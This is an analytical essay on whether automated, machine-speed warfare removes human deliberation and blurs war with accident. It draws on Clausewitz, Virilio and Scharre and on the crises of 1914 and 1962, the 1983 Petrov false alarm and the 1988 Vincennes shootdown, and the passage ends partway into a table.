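# Whether removing human deliberation from war makes conflict indistinguishable from accident

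## The argument and the terms it rests on

Since at least the 1980s, militaries have let machines do some of the work of finding, choosing and firing at targets, and artificial intelligence is increasing the machines' share. Until now, the people in command have usually had some time to deliberate, which means weighing evidence, aims and consequences before they order, permit or withhold force. A cabinet does this when it spends an afternoon on a doubtful radar report. Some writers on war argue that if machines fight too fast for anyone to deliberate, wars will start and spread without anybody deciding on them, and will no longer differ from accidents.

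In a hypothetical case, two states that dislike each other but are at peace face each other across a strait. A battery on the northern shore tracks a drone from a southern frigate, classifies it as an incoming missile and shoots it down. The frigate's automated defences detect a launch from the shore and fire at the battery. A second northern battery fires at the frigate. The exchange takes less than a minute, and nineteen sailors are dead before anyone has telephoned either government.

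This clash could be described as a war, an accident or an attack. It seems like a war because two armed forces fought, and like an accident because nobody in either government wanted a fight that day. It also seems like an attack, if an attack is force that somebody chose to use against an adversary (the law has its own definition), because each weapon hit what its sensors had picked out.

### The premises and where they come from

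Set out in steps, the argument for calling it an accident is short:

1. A political decision separates war from accident. In a war, somebody with authority chose force for a purpose.
2. Machine speed leaves no room for such a decision between the trigger and the exchange of fire.
3. So the exchange has the structure of an accident: a chain of events in which each causes the next and nobody chose the whole.

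Step 1 comes from *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, published posthumously in 1832. Its best-known formula is that war is the continuation of policy by other means. Clausewitz saw chance and error throughout war, but he held that a government fights for a purpose, which determines how much effort it makes and when it stops. In theory, he argued, two opponents who must each outdo the other will drive violence to its limit. He thought this seldom happens partly because war is a series of acts rather than a single blow, so each side can judge from one act how much to put into the next. On that reasoning, a war without intervals would lose one of the things that restrain it.

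The French urbanist Paul Virilio, born in 1932, developed a theory he called dromology, the study of the logic of speed. Douglas Kellner's *Virilio, War, and Technology* summarises his argument that politics consists of discussion and consensus-building, which need time, and that faster weapons and media use up that time. Virilio also held that every technology brings its own kind of accident. He combines the two ideas in *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, a conversation with Armitage about NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. They discuss the automation of warfare, and Virilio predicts that war will soon be replaced by "the integral accident", which will itself be the continuation of politics by other means. Unlike the accident caused by an atomic bomb, which happens in a particular place, the integral accident spreads through linked information systems and has no single location. Virilio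 compares it to what stock traders call systemic risk. The abstract of *The Paul Virilio Reader* (2000) credits him with the thesis that "accident is becoming indistinguishable from attack".

Virilio's argument is more prophecy than analysis. His main evidence for the integral accident is the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, which he blames on automated trading programmes, though few economists would call them the main cause. Kellner admires Virilio's work on war but finds him one-sided about technology and notes that he never sets out a systematic theory of it. Virilio also never explains how one automated weapon would set off another.

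Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons, such as the batteries in the strait, select and attack targets without further human action. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. The minute in the strait is a small flash war. The name comes from the sudden "flash crashes" of automated financial markets.

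Scharre's later article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), explains why states might knowingly let this happen. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but faster. A state that automates to protect itself makes its rivals less safe, so they automate too, and all of them may end up worse off. Political leaders would then command forces that act faster than they could make decisions, and would find it hard to limit or end a war. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Scharre said such a loss of control was perhaps several decades away and described today's machine-run combat as narrow, mostly the defence of ships and bases against incoming missiles and rockets.

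Tshilidzi Marwala sounds more urgent in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (April 2026), where he argues that the usual openings for diplomacy disappear as the gap between a model's forecast and a system's action approaches zero. Yet he and Scharre claim only that war may escape control, not that it will turn into accident. That stronger conclusion is Virilio's, and the whole argument requires joining it to the mechanism Scharre describes.

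The argument is weak in two places. First, whether step 2 holds depends on the weapon. A ballistic missile that takes half an hour to cross an ocean leaves some minutes for thought, however fast the computers at either end are, while short-range missiles or attacks on computer networks may leave none. The second weakness is in the move from step 2 to step 3. No one decided anything during that minute in the strait, but somebody had earlier decided to switch on the batteries and what they would fire at. A navy that mines a harbour has also made a decision, and nobody calls it an accident when an enemy warship strikes a mine. On this view, automation moves the decision earlier but does not remove it.

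The example of the mine also suggests the reply. If the mine sinks a fishing boat two years after the peace treaty, people would call the sinking an accident. A decision made in advance covers only the outcomes that the person foresaw and wanted, or at least accepted. The dispute is over how much of a crisis anyone can foresee well enough to write it into a weapon's settings.

### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

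Even someone who grants all three steps has to ask what "indistinguishable from accident" means. An act of force can be indistinguishable from an accident

- in origin: nobody intended it;
- in appearance: the adversary cannot tell whether anybody intended it;
- in consequence: the adversary answers it in the same way whether anybody intended it or not.

These come apart, as the strait shows if one changes the story a little.

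Suppose the northern battery fired because of a software fault. The northern defence minister rings her southern counterpart within the hour, sends him the battery's logs and offers compensation. He believes her, and the southern fleet, which would have sailed after an ordered attack, stays in port. The shot was an accident in origin, and the south can tell that it was and treats it as one.

Now suppose that a northern admiral ordered the shot and altered the logs to show a fault. The southern government cannot tell whether the shot was deliberate, so it waits. A month later it intercepts a message revealing the admiral's order, and it blockades his port, although it would have accepted compensation for a genuine fault. The attack looked like an accident for a month, but it was intentional all along, and the southern government responded to that intent once it learned of it.

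In a last version, the northern president announces on television that she has ordered the battery to fire, and then it fires. Nobody can doubt the attack's origin or misread its appearance. But the southern crew has set the frigate's defences to fire back at any launcher within two seconds, and the defences would have responded the same way if a fault had caused the launch, so the attack resembles an accident only in its consequences.

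The forged logs show why time matters. A government that cannot tell whether an action was ordered or caused by a fault may still wait to respond until it can. If it must respond at once, it has to treat both the same way, so actions that look the same also have the same consequences.

Accidental and deliberate conflict can have similar consequences even when no machine is involved. HCSS, a strategic studies centre in The Hague, observes that escalation easily reinforces itself whether the trigger was accidental, inadvertent or deliberate, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself. An essay in Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts may be readier to forgive a human error, such as the mistaken shooting-down of an aircraft, than an error by an AI-directed system. Governments that felt this way might recognise an accident and still punish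 it because the rival had handed a lethal decision to a machine, a possibility that none of the three meanings covers.

If steps 1 to 3 are sound, they show that war without human deliberation starts in the way an accident does. They leave open the factual questions of whether an adversary could see the difference and whether it would act on it. For any given incident, one has to find out whether speed removed the time to deliberate, whether deliberation restrained anyone, and whether those involved could tell an attack from an accident.

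### What deliberation contributes

The loss of deliberation matters only if deliberation does some good. Those who want to keep it say that it lets people check the evidence, weigh the stakes, and send and read signals, and that it makes someone answerable.

Checking is the simplest. An officer with ten minutes can check with a second radar station, or reflect that a lone missile from a frigate in peacetime makes no sense. Weighing the stakes is harder to put into rules. Scharre's example is an order that commanders can give people: "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." Nobody could write down exactly what it forbids. A northern officer under that order might still let a doubtful contact come closer, judging that a damaged battery is a smaller loss than a war. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same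 way, though he allows that they may.

Signalling is the use of acts or messages to show an adversary what a state intends and how far it will go, as when a frigate stops just short of a line the other side has declared. The Just Security essay argues that in a crisis leaders need above all to know the adversary's resolve, which they cannot learn by counting missiles. It predicts that automation will make such signals harder to send and to read, and adds that people are prone to see intention where there is none. In the strait, a southern minister might well read the loss of the drone as a message.

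Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues against the fear that states will stumble into wars. He finds that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. When the stakes are high, leaders hold back, talk to the adversary directly or through others, and look for arrangements that let both sides claim success. But a believer in the speed argument can accept this history and still conclude that states could stumble into wars in the future, because people were making the decisions in the cases he studied. Only cases in which decision-makers ran short of time can help to choose between the two readings.

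Answerability matters after an attack, when the government that suffered it wants someone to apologise, pay or stand trial, and its citizens want to know who got them into the fight. According to the Just Security essay, complex AI systems merge operators, regulators and designers into one collective agent, rather like "the market", that is hard to check beforehand or hold to account later. Virilio had the same worry when he told Armitage that the tragedy of war no longer passes through a human being with moral responsibilities.

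The four need not occur together. A machine might check evidence better than a tired lieutenant and still leave nobody accountable for the result.

### Terms of art

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) adopts a common definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Strategists classify escalation by the intentions of the side that crossed the threshold.

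| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation | A step up in violence that the side taking it chose as a step up | Germany begins unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War |
| Inadvertent escalation | A chosen act that the other side takes as a step up, though its authors did not mean it as one | UN forces advance through North Korea in 1950, and China enters the war |
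| Accidental escalation | A step up that follows from an act nobody in authority chose, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain raids Berlin the next night |
| Crisis stability | A condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first | Two navies can each lose a ship and still defend their coasts, so both can wait |
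| Second-strike capability | The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack | Missile submarines at sea survive the destruction of their home port |
| Human in the loop | A person must approve each use of force | An officer turns a key for every missile |
| Human on the loop | A person can only veto the use of force | The battery fires unless an officer cancels within ten seconds |
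| Human out of the loop | A person can neither approve nor veto | The officer learns of the shot from the log |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | An operator reads "hostile" on the screen and never looks at the target's height and speed |

The kinds of escalation overlap in practice. Johnson's hardest case is a leader who uses nuclear weapons because of a false alarm from an early-warning system. The launch counts as deliberate because the leader chose it, but it responds to an attack that never happened. Johnson concludes that a binary division between deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use is "inherently problematic". If so, decision and accident were already hard to tell apart when people made all the decisions, and speed can at most make it harder.

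Crisis stability connects these terms to the machines. A state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike has a reason to strike early, and a secure second-strike capability removes much of that reason. Johnson adds that when an armed force depends heavily on one resource, such as its digital networks, both sides have a motive to go first, because the adversary wants to disable the resource and the owner wants to act while it still works.

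A person in the loop is not necessarily deliberating. An officer with ten seconds to cancel a shot has a formal veto, but probably too little time to deliberate. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders short of time may defer more and more to the machine. It argues that unless all sides have some means of halting an escalation between machines, human involvement may only delay the escalation, and could even make it worse by adding confusion.

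### The case for automation

Defenders of automation make two main claims. One is that machines will make fewer errors. Militaries have long handed tasks to technology to take human fallibility out of war and make it more precise and less destructive. Nuclear forces face a strict version of this demand, which Scharre calls the always/never dilemma: the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Safeguards against an unauthorised launch tend to get in the way of an authorised one. Defenders argue that well-designed AI could improve both reliability and safety. In the strait, a better classifier would have recognised the drone as a drone, and there would have been no exchange.

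The other claim is that automation will make crises more stable. Leaders who receive a warning of a missile attack have minutes to respond. If machines collect and sort the evidence faster, leaders have more of that time to deliberate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre added that AI may let states see more of what their rivals are doing, which would make a surprise attack harder to prepare and less tempting. He pointed to the American intelligence and satellite images that exposed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine. He also cited the front lines there, where drones spot troops gathering for an assault and give the defenders time to get ready.

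## July 1914 and October 1962: two crises with time to deliberate

Leaders in July 1914 and October 1962 had time to deliberate and did not have to keep pace with a computer. Thirty-seven days passed between the murder of the Austrian heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Britain's entry into the First World War. President John F. Kennedy had nearly two weeks between learning that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and hearing that it would remove them. The first crisis ended in a war that killed some twenty million people and the second in a settlement, so having time to deliberate does not by itself prevent war.

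### Trains and telegrams

For most of July 1914 little happened in public while Austria-Hungary worked out what to demand of Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Less than two weeks after it delivered its demands, most of Europe's major powers were at war.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on secret preparations for mobilising; Serbia accepts most of the ultimatum |
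| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary; the Tsar approves general mobilisation, then cancels it |
| 30 July | The Tsar orders general mobilisation after all |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain enters the war |

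Mobilisation turned a peacetime army into a wartime one. Reservists left their jobs, collected rifles and boots at a depot, and travelled to the frontier by rail with their horses, guns and fodder. Planners worked out years ahead which train would use which stretch of track, and when. According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, Germany needed 20,800 trains. If one army corps changed its destination, its trains would take up track that others needed, and the delays would spread.

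In 1914, generals refused to alter a plan once it had started. On 1 August the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, believed for a few hours that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia instead. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section, later wrote a book to show that it could have been done. Russian generals similarly objected to mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, saying it would disrupt a later general mobilisation.

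Germany's plan left the least room for delay. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, so it intended to leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its army against France and win there before the Russians were ready. Every day of Russian preparation reduced that lead. Moltke warned on 28 July that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us". The plan also rested on a belief that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera (1984) finds that this belief spread across Europe even as machine guns and barbed wire made it less true, and quotes the German chancellor's expectation of "a brief storm".

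The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had a chance to stop the crisis on 28 July. That morning the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and concluded that there was no longer a reason for war. He suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade, just across the river from their territory, and halt there until Serbia kept its promises. Bethmann sent the idea to Vienna late in the evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold the Austrians back. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed much the same thing a day later, but the Austrians never agreed to it.

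Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II wrote to each other directly, in English, signing themselves Willy and Nicky. A telegram from Wilhelm on the evening of 29 July moved Nicholas to cancel the general mobilisation he had just approved. A few hours later Nicholas told Wilhelm, apparently to reassure him, that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, and only for defence. Wilhelm took this to mean the Russians were almost a week ahead of him in their preparations, and he lost interest in mediating.

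On the afternoon of 30 July the Tsar still balked at the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, insisted that Russia must meet the war fully armed, and the Tsar gave way. The Russian chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had promised that once he had the order to mobilize he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to reverse it. Deliberation had restrained the Tsar for less than a day, and Yanushkevich planned to prevent a second delay.

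### Did the timetables cause the war?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* introduces the subject with this line. In *War by Timetable* (1969), Taylor argued that the powers' war plans, especially Germany's, made a general war unavoidable once anyone set them in motion. If he was right, 1914 is an early case of a process that ran too fast for political deliberation, though it depended on railways rather than software.

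Marc Trachtenberg replies in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short talks that would normally have ended in an agreement. But he does not think the timetables took anyone by surprise, because leaders knew that mobilisation might well bring war and chose it anyway. The Russians hid their preparations of 24 and 25 July, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. On 30 July the French urged them to claim they were slowing down while carrying on.

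Trachtenberg also asks why the governments were negotiating at all. Until 29 July the Germans thought that Russia was bluffing. That day Bethmann learned that Russia had mobilised against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement, and he refused to let the Austrians drag Germany into a world war "wantonly and without regard to our advice". Grey also made his most useful offers in the last three days. The military measures pushed the diplomats into serious talks, which might not have happened otherwise, but also took away the time they needed to finish.

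Earlier crises also count against Taylor's argument. The moderator of *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a Cambridge University Press round table of historians, points out that the powers had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. They had railways and mobilisation plans then too, but by 1914 the amount of risk governments were willing to run had changed.

Dale Copeland, responding to Trachtenberg in the same forum, thinks even this is too lenient on Germany. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight later, so the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters. If he is right, the war resulted from German leaders' deliberation, and people cannot always be relied on to restrain machines, because they may themselves want to fight.

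It was also hard to tell what anyone intended. On 27 July Sazonov spoke to the German ambassador of building a "golden bridge" for Austria. At about the same time he cabled Russia's ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Even with a century of published documents, Trachtenberg cannot establish what Sazonov was ready to offer, and the German ambassador had only the conversation to judge by. According to MIT lecture notes on the causes of the war, the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, also falsely assured Russia that Germany would tolerate a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary.

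The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey rejects the idea of accidental war. "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'," he wrote in *The Causes of War*, though leaders often do not intend the war to be so long and bloody, or to lose it. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann accepts this for 1914, saying that the leaders were awake but thought they were playing chess when they were throwing dice. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply Blainey's view to Taiwan, arguing that a mishap can give a government a pretext for a war it already wants but cannot make it want one. They recall that an American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and that a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Both incidents killed people, but neither brought the two countries close to war.

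Blainey's rule holds up partly because he counts the intentions of officers as well as governments. In 1931 Japanese army officers seized the Chinese city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without permission from Tokyo. Blainey treats this as a rare exception to the rule that governments decide on war, but not as an accident, since the officers meant to do it. Even so, Mukden comes close to accidental escalation as strategists define it. Pottinger and Turpin's account of the mood in 1914 is too simple. They stress the general confidence in a short and victorious war, but the evidence Trachtenberg collects indicates that Moltke and some of his colleagues expected a long and gruelling one. That expectation makes the decision to go to war look worse, but it was still a decision. A larger limit on Blainey's evidence, as on Lin-Greenberg's, is that it comes from cases in which people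 had time to decide.

### 27 October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, soon known as the Executive Committee or ExComm, and on that first day he and most of them leaned towards an air strike. If he had needed to respond within hours, he would probably have ordered one.

By 20 October opinion had moved towards a naval blockade. In the minutes of that day's meeting, printed as JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), one participant rejects even an ultimatum backed by the threat of an air attack as too risky, and accepts that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. The next day ExComm agreed that if the other side shot down a U-2, the high-altitude plane that took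 the photographs, American aircraft would attack the anti-aircraft site responsible. Kennedy kept the decision to attack for himself. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could make it only if nobody could reach the president and the evidence of hostile action was very clear.

On the morning of Saturday 27 October, Moscow broadcast a new demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. While ExComm debated it, Major Rudolf Anderson was flying a U-2 across Cuba. The Soviet air defences there had gone to full combat readiness the night before and could track him in real time. According to HistoryNet, their standing orders were to hold fire unless the Americans attacked. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that General Stepan Grechko, in a bunker near Havana, heard that unit commanders were insisting on shooting the plane down. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded all Soviet forces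 on the island, was ill and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. Grechko told another deputy, Leonid Garbuz, that the plane had been circling above them for more than an hour.

The generals tried and failed to reach Pliyev. According to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), Anderson had just flown over a battery of Soviet cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo and was about to leave with the photographs. Grechko gave the order to fire. JFK+50's *Black Saturday, October 27, 1962* (2012) puts the launch of the two missiles at 11:19 a.m. Washington time. Malinovsky (1962), the Soviet defence minister, reported almost exactly the same time to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and said the aim had been to prevent the Americans from getting the photographs.

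The shot was accidental escalation by the strategists' definition, because nobody with the authority to order it had done so. But the two generals in the bunker chose to fire, for a sensible military reason, after watching the plane for over an hour and discussing what to do. They did not know how close the two governments were to a settlement, so they could not weigh the most important consequence of firing. Human deliberation did not help because the people deliberating lacked the authority and information the decision required.

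At about midday another U-2, which had been collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. According to Today in History's *U-2 Shot Down Over Cuba*, American interceptors carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to bring it home. Roger Hilsman, the State Department official who told Kennedy, remembered him saying, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word."

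That afternoon American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but Soviet submarine officers later said the explanation never reached them. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo and, according to Today in History, would have fired it but for one officer's dissenting vote. Some other accounts of what happened on board are less dramatic.

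ExComm met again at four. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows how little its members knew. McNamara reported that one plane was overdue and that others had met fire from the ground. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that it was "impossible to draw any conclusions" from an attack on a single plane. The military chiefs wanted a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later. Kennedy put off deciding whether to return fire until the next day, when he would know whether the attacks had continued and what Moscow had answered through U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations. Later, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read out a report that the U-2's wreckage was on the ground and its pilot was dead. Taylor urged an attack on the site the next day. McNamara, who had argued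 for the blockade a week earlier, said that invasion had become almost inevitable, but Kennedy still did not order the strike.

The State Department's *October 27, 1962*, a list of the day's papers, includes a two-page memorandum on how the Soviets would probably respond if the Americans hit an anti-aircraft site. If the plan had been to retaliate immediately, officials would have had no time to read the memorandum.

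At about a quarter to eight Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He warned Dobrynin that the Americans would fire back if the Soviets fired on more planes, and secretly promised that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. ExComm's third meeting of the day began at nine. President Kennedy called up 24 air reserve squadrons with 14,000 men. He said that if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day, and he knew the result of U Thant's talks, the United States should destroy the anti-aircraft sites. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) also records that he did not approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane.

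Neither leader could be sure what the other had intended that day, and each allowed for the possibility of a mistake. In his letter of 28 October, Khrushchev complained about the flight over Siberia and asked whether it was a provocation. He pointed out that the Soviets could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, which might have pushed them to "a fateful step". But in the same letter he agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error, and said he regretted it. Moscow knew more than Washington about the plane shot down over Cuba. Defence minister Malinovsky, in his *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), signed with a code name, told Pliyev that Pliyev had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging.

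The Americans did not learn for decades who had ordered the shot that brought down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. Kennedy could leave the question open overnight, so he waited without knowing whether it was an attack or a blunder. That willingness to wait did not last. In *The NSC Executive Committee* (1962), a White House memorandum of 8 November released by the CIA, officials proposed to establish the facts "beyond any reasonable doubt" after any new attack on a plane. But if a missile site attacked a U-2, they wrote, Washington should "probably assume that this is a deliberate Soviet decision" and strike the site at about the same time as its message reached Khrushchev. That assumption would have been wrong about the U-2 shot down on 27 October.

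### The threat that leaves something to chance

Neither side in 1962 could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the war would have destroyed it too. The American economist Thomas Schelling had described an alternative in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state can threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side would choose, and keep that risk high until the other side gives way.

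History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Thomas Schelling's best-known illustration, in which two climbers, roped together, quarrel beside a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But another History News Network piece describes how one of them can start to dance towards the edge, which makes the danger that both will fall real enough to use in bargaining.

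Suppose war would mean a loss of 1,000 units for each side, and the prize is worth 10 units to one side and 3 to the other. Neither side would choose certain war to win the prize, but a 0.5 per cent chance of war has an expected loss of only 5. The side that values the prize at 10 will accept that risk, and the side that values it at 3 does better to give in. The threat works because it reveals which side cares more, as military preparations did in Trachtenberg's account of 1914.

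For this to work, both sides must understand the risk and know what would end it. Russia's secret preparations in July 1914 did not meet this condition. They could not persuade the German government while they stayed secret, and when news of them leaked, they mainly alarmed the German generals. It was the mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, which Russia did not hide, that roused Bethmann. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) also examines how fear can make each side more likely to strike, because each expects that the other, fearing an attack, will strike first.

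Schelling's theory complicates the distinction between war and accident. If Anderson's death had led to war, neither leader would have chosen the shot that killed him, but both had chosen to run a crisis in which such a shot was possible, and each was counting on the other's fear of it. An accident would have triggered the war, but the leaders' policies had made that accident dangerous.

Automated weapons could serve the same purpose. A government that tells its rival it has switched on its automated batteries in a disputed strait is warning that the situation may escape control, and Soviet planners later automated part of a nuclear threat. But the bargaining Schelling described requires pauses in which one side can back down. If the whole escalation takes a minute, the risk can pressure the other side only before the first shot.

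In October 1962 even a leader who wanted to give way had trouble getting that message to the other side. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy in full. Dobrynin recalled that his embassy sent its cables through Western Union, which sent a bicycle messenger to collect them. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone. Text gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think before they answered.

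During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving his carriers were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers watching the aircraft could have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

Pottinger and Turpin are sceptical about hotlines. They argue that leaders do not go to war for want of a working phone number for the White House, and they note that Beijing has several times suspended military communication with Washington, usually to get concessions for restoring it. Their argument is reasonable for a government that wants a war, but weaker for a case like Johnson's, in which neither side wanted one and the danger lay in a misreading. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 also relies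 on the hope that communication can correct a misreading. Such a link speeds up communication between governments, but it helps only if the forces involved wait for the message.

### What differed besides time

The best evidence that deliberation encourages restraint is that Kennedy's advisers moved from favouring bombing to favouring a blockade between 16 and 20 October. They were the same people looking at much the same missiles, but they had had four days to think. On 27 October, however, after eleven days of discussion, McNamara and the chiefs were again talking about air strikes and invasion, and the delay in attacking came mainly from the president.

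Kennedy could wait because a day's delay was unlikely to lose him a war. He worried about wasting 24 hours while the Soviets finished more missiles, but the United States had a second-strike capability and far larger conventional forces around Cuba than the Soviets had. In Berlin in 1914, Moltke believed that each day of Russian preparation brought Germany nearer to defeat.

The leaders of 1962 also gave more thought to the terms of a settlement. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little any capital considered them in 1914. The ExComm records contain many possible terms, such as a pledge not to invade Cuba or a trade of the missiles in Turkey, along with discussion of how to present the trade to the Turks. Reaching terms was also simpler for two governments than for half a dozen with alliances to keep.

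Many people in 1914 expected a short war, and even the pessimists could suppose that their country would survive it. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not count on that. Kennedy had also read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, published in 1962, which describes heads of state trying to back away from war in 1914 while military schedules pulled them forward. According to his brother, Kennedy said he did not want anyone to write a book called *The Missiles of October*. Trachtenberg doubts Tuchman's account of 1914, but it may still have helped to prevent a war in 1962.

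Even so, Kennedy had held off retaliating only once. He had ordered strikes on the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired again on 28 October, but Khrushchev's acceptance came over the radio that morning, before anyone shot at another plane.

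## Warnings misread in 1983, 1988 and 2003

In October 1962 Kennedy could wait until the next morning to decide how to respond to a doubtful attack. Officers who watch for missiles and aircraft rarely have more than a few minutes to decide, and most of what they know about an attack comes from a machine. In 1983 a Soviet officer rightly dismissed his computer's report of American missiles. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that their computers were tracking accurately. In 2003 American batteries in Iraq destroyed two allied aircraft that the software had misidentified as missiles. These cases help test the claim by defenders of automation that machines will make fewer errors than people, because they include errors by both.

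### Five missiles

The Soviet Union put its Oko ("eye") satellites into service in 1982. They monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines and could report a launch several minutes before ground radars, which detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon.

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, saw the system report one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, and President Ronald Reagan had called it a massacre.

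A missile from an American silo needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Petrov's superiors and the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would need most of that time if the attack was real. By his own account, Petrov reported a false alarm after about five minutes.

He explained why in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles when they had more than a thousand. He distrusted Oko because he thought the military had rushed it into service. The operators who studied the satellite images could not find any rocket exhaust, and the ground radars had not picked anything up. He still thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He also thought his civilian education had helped, since his colleagues were career soldiers trained to give and obey orders. Investigators later concluded that the satellites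 had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's argument about the five missiles was sensible, but it depended on the kind of fault he faced. In November 1979 an exercise scenario got into American warning computers and filled the screens with a full-scale Soviet attack. An officer who relied only on the number of missiles would have believed the warning. The Americans found that it was false by checking their satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

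Nobody knows whether a different report from Petrov would have led to war. He had no authority to launch anything. When an organisation honoured him at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there said that neither Moscow nor Washington would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the radars would have failed to confirm the attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought, however, that the Soviet leadership was so primed to expect an attack that it might have retaliated in the few minutes it had. Either way, the people above Petrov would have had less time than he did, and they knew less about the satellites.

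### What Aegis recorded

The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a ship can track and attack many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

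Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes analysed and compared them minute by minute with the crew's testimony. The results appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
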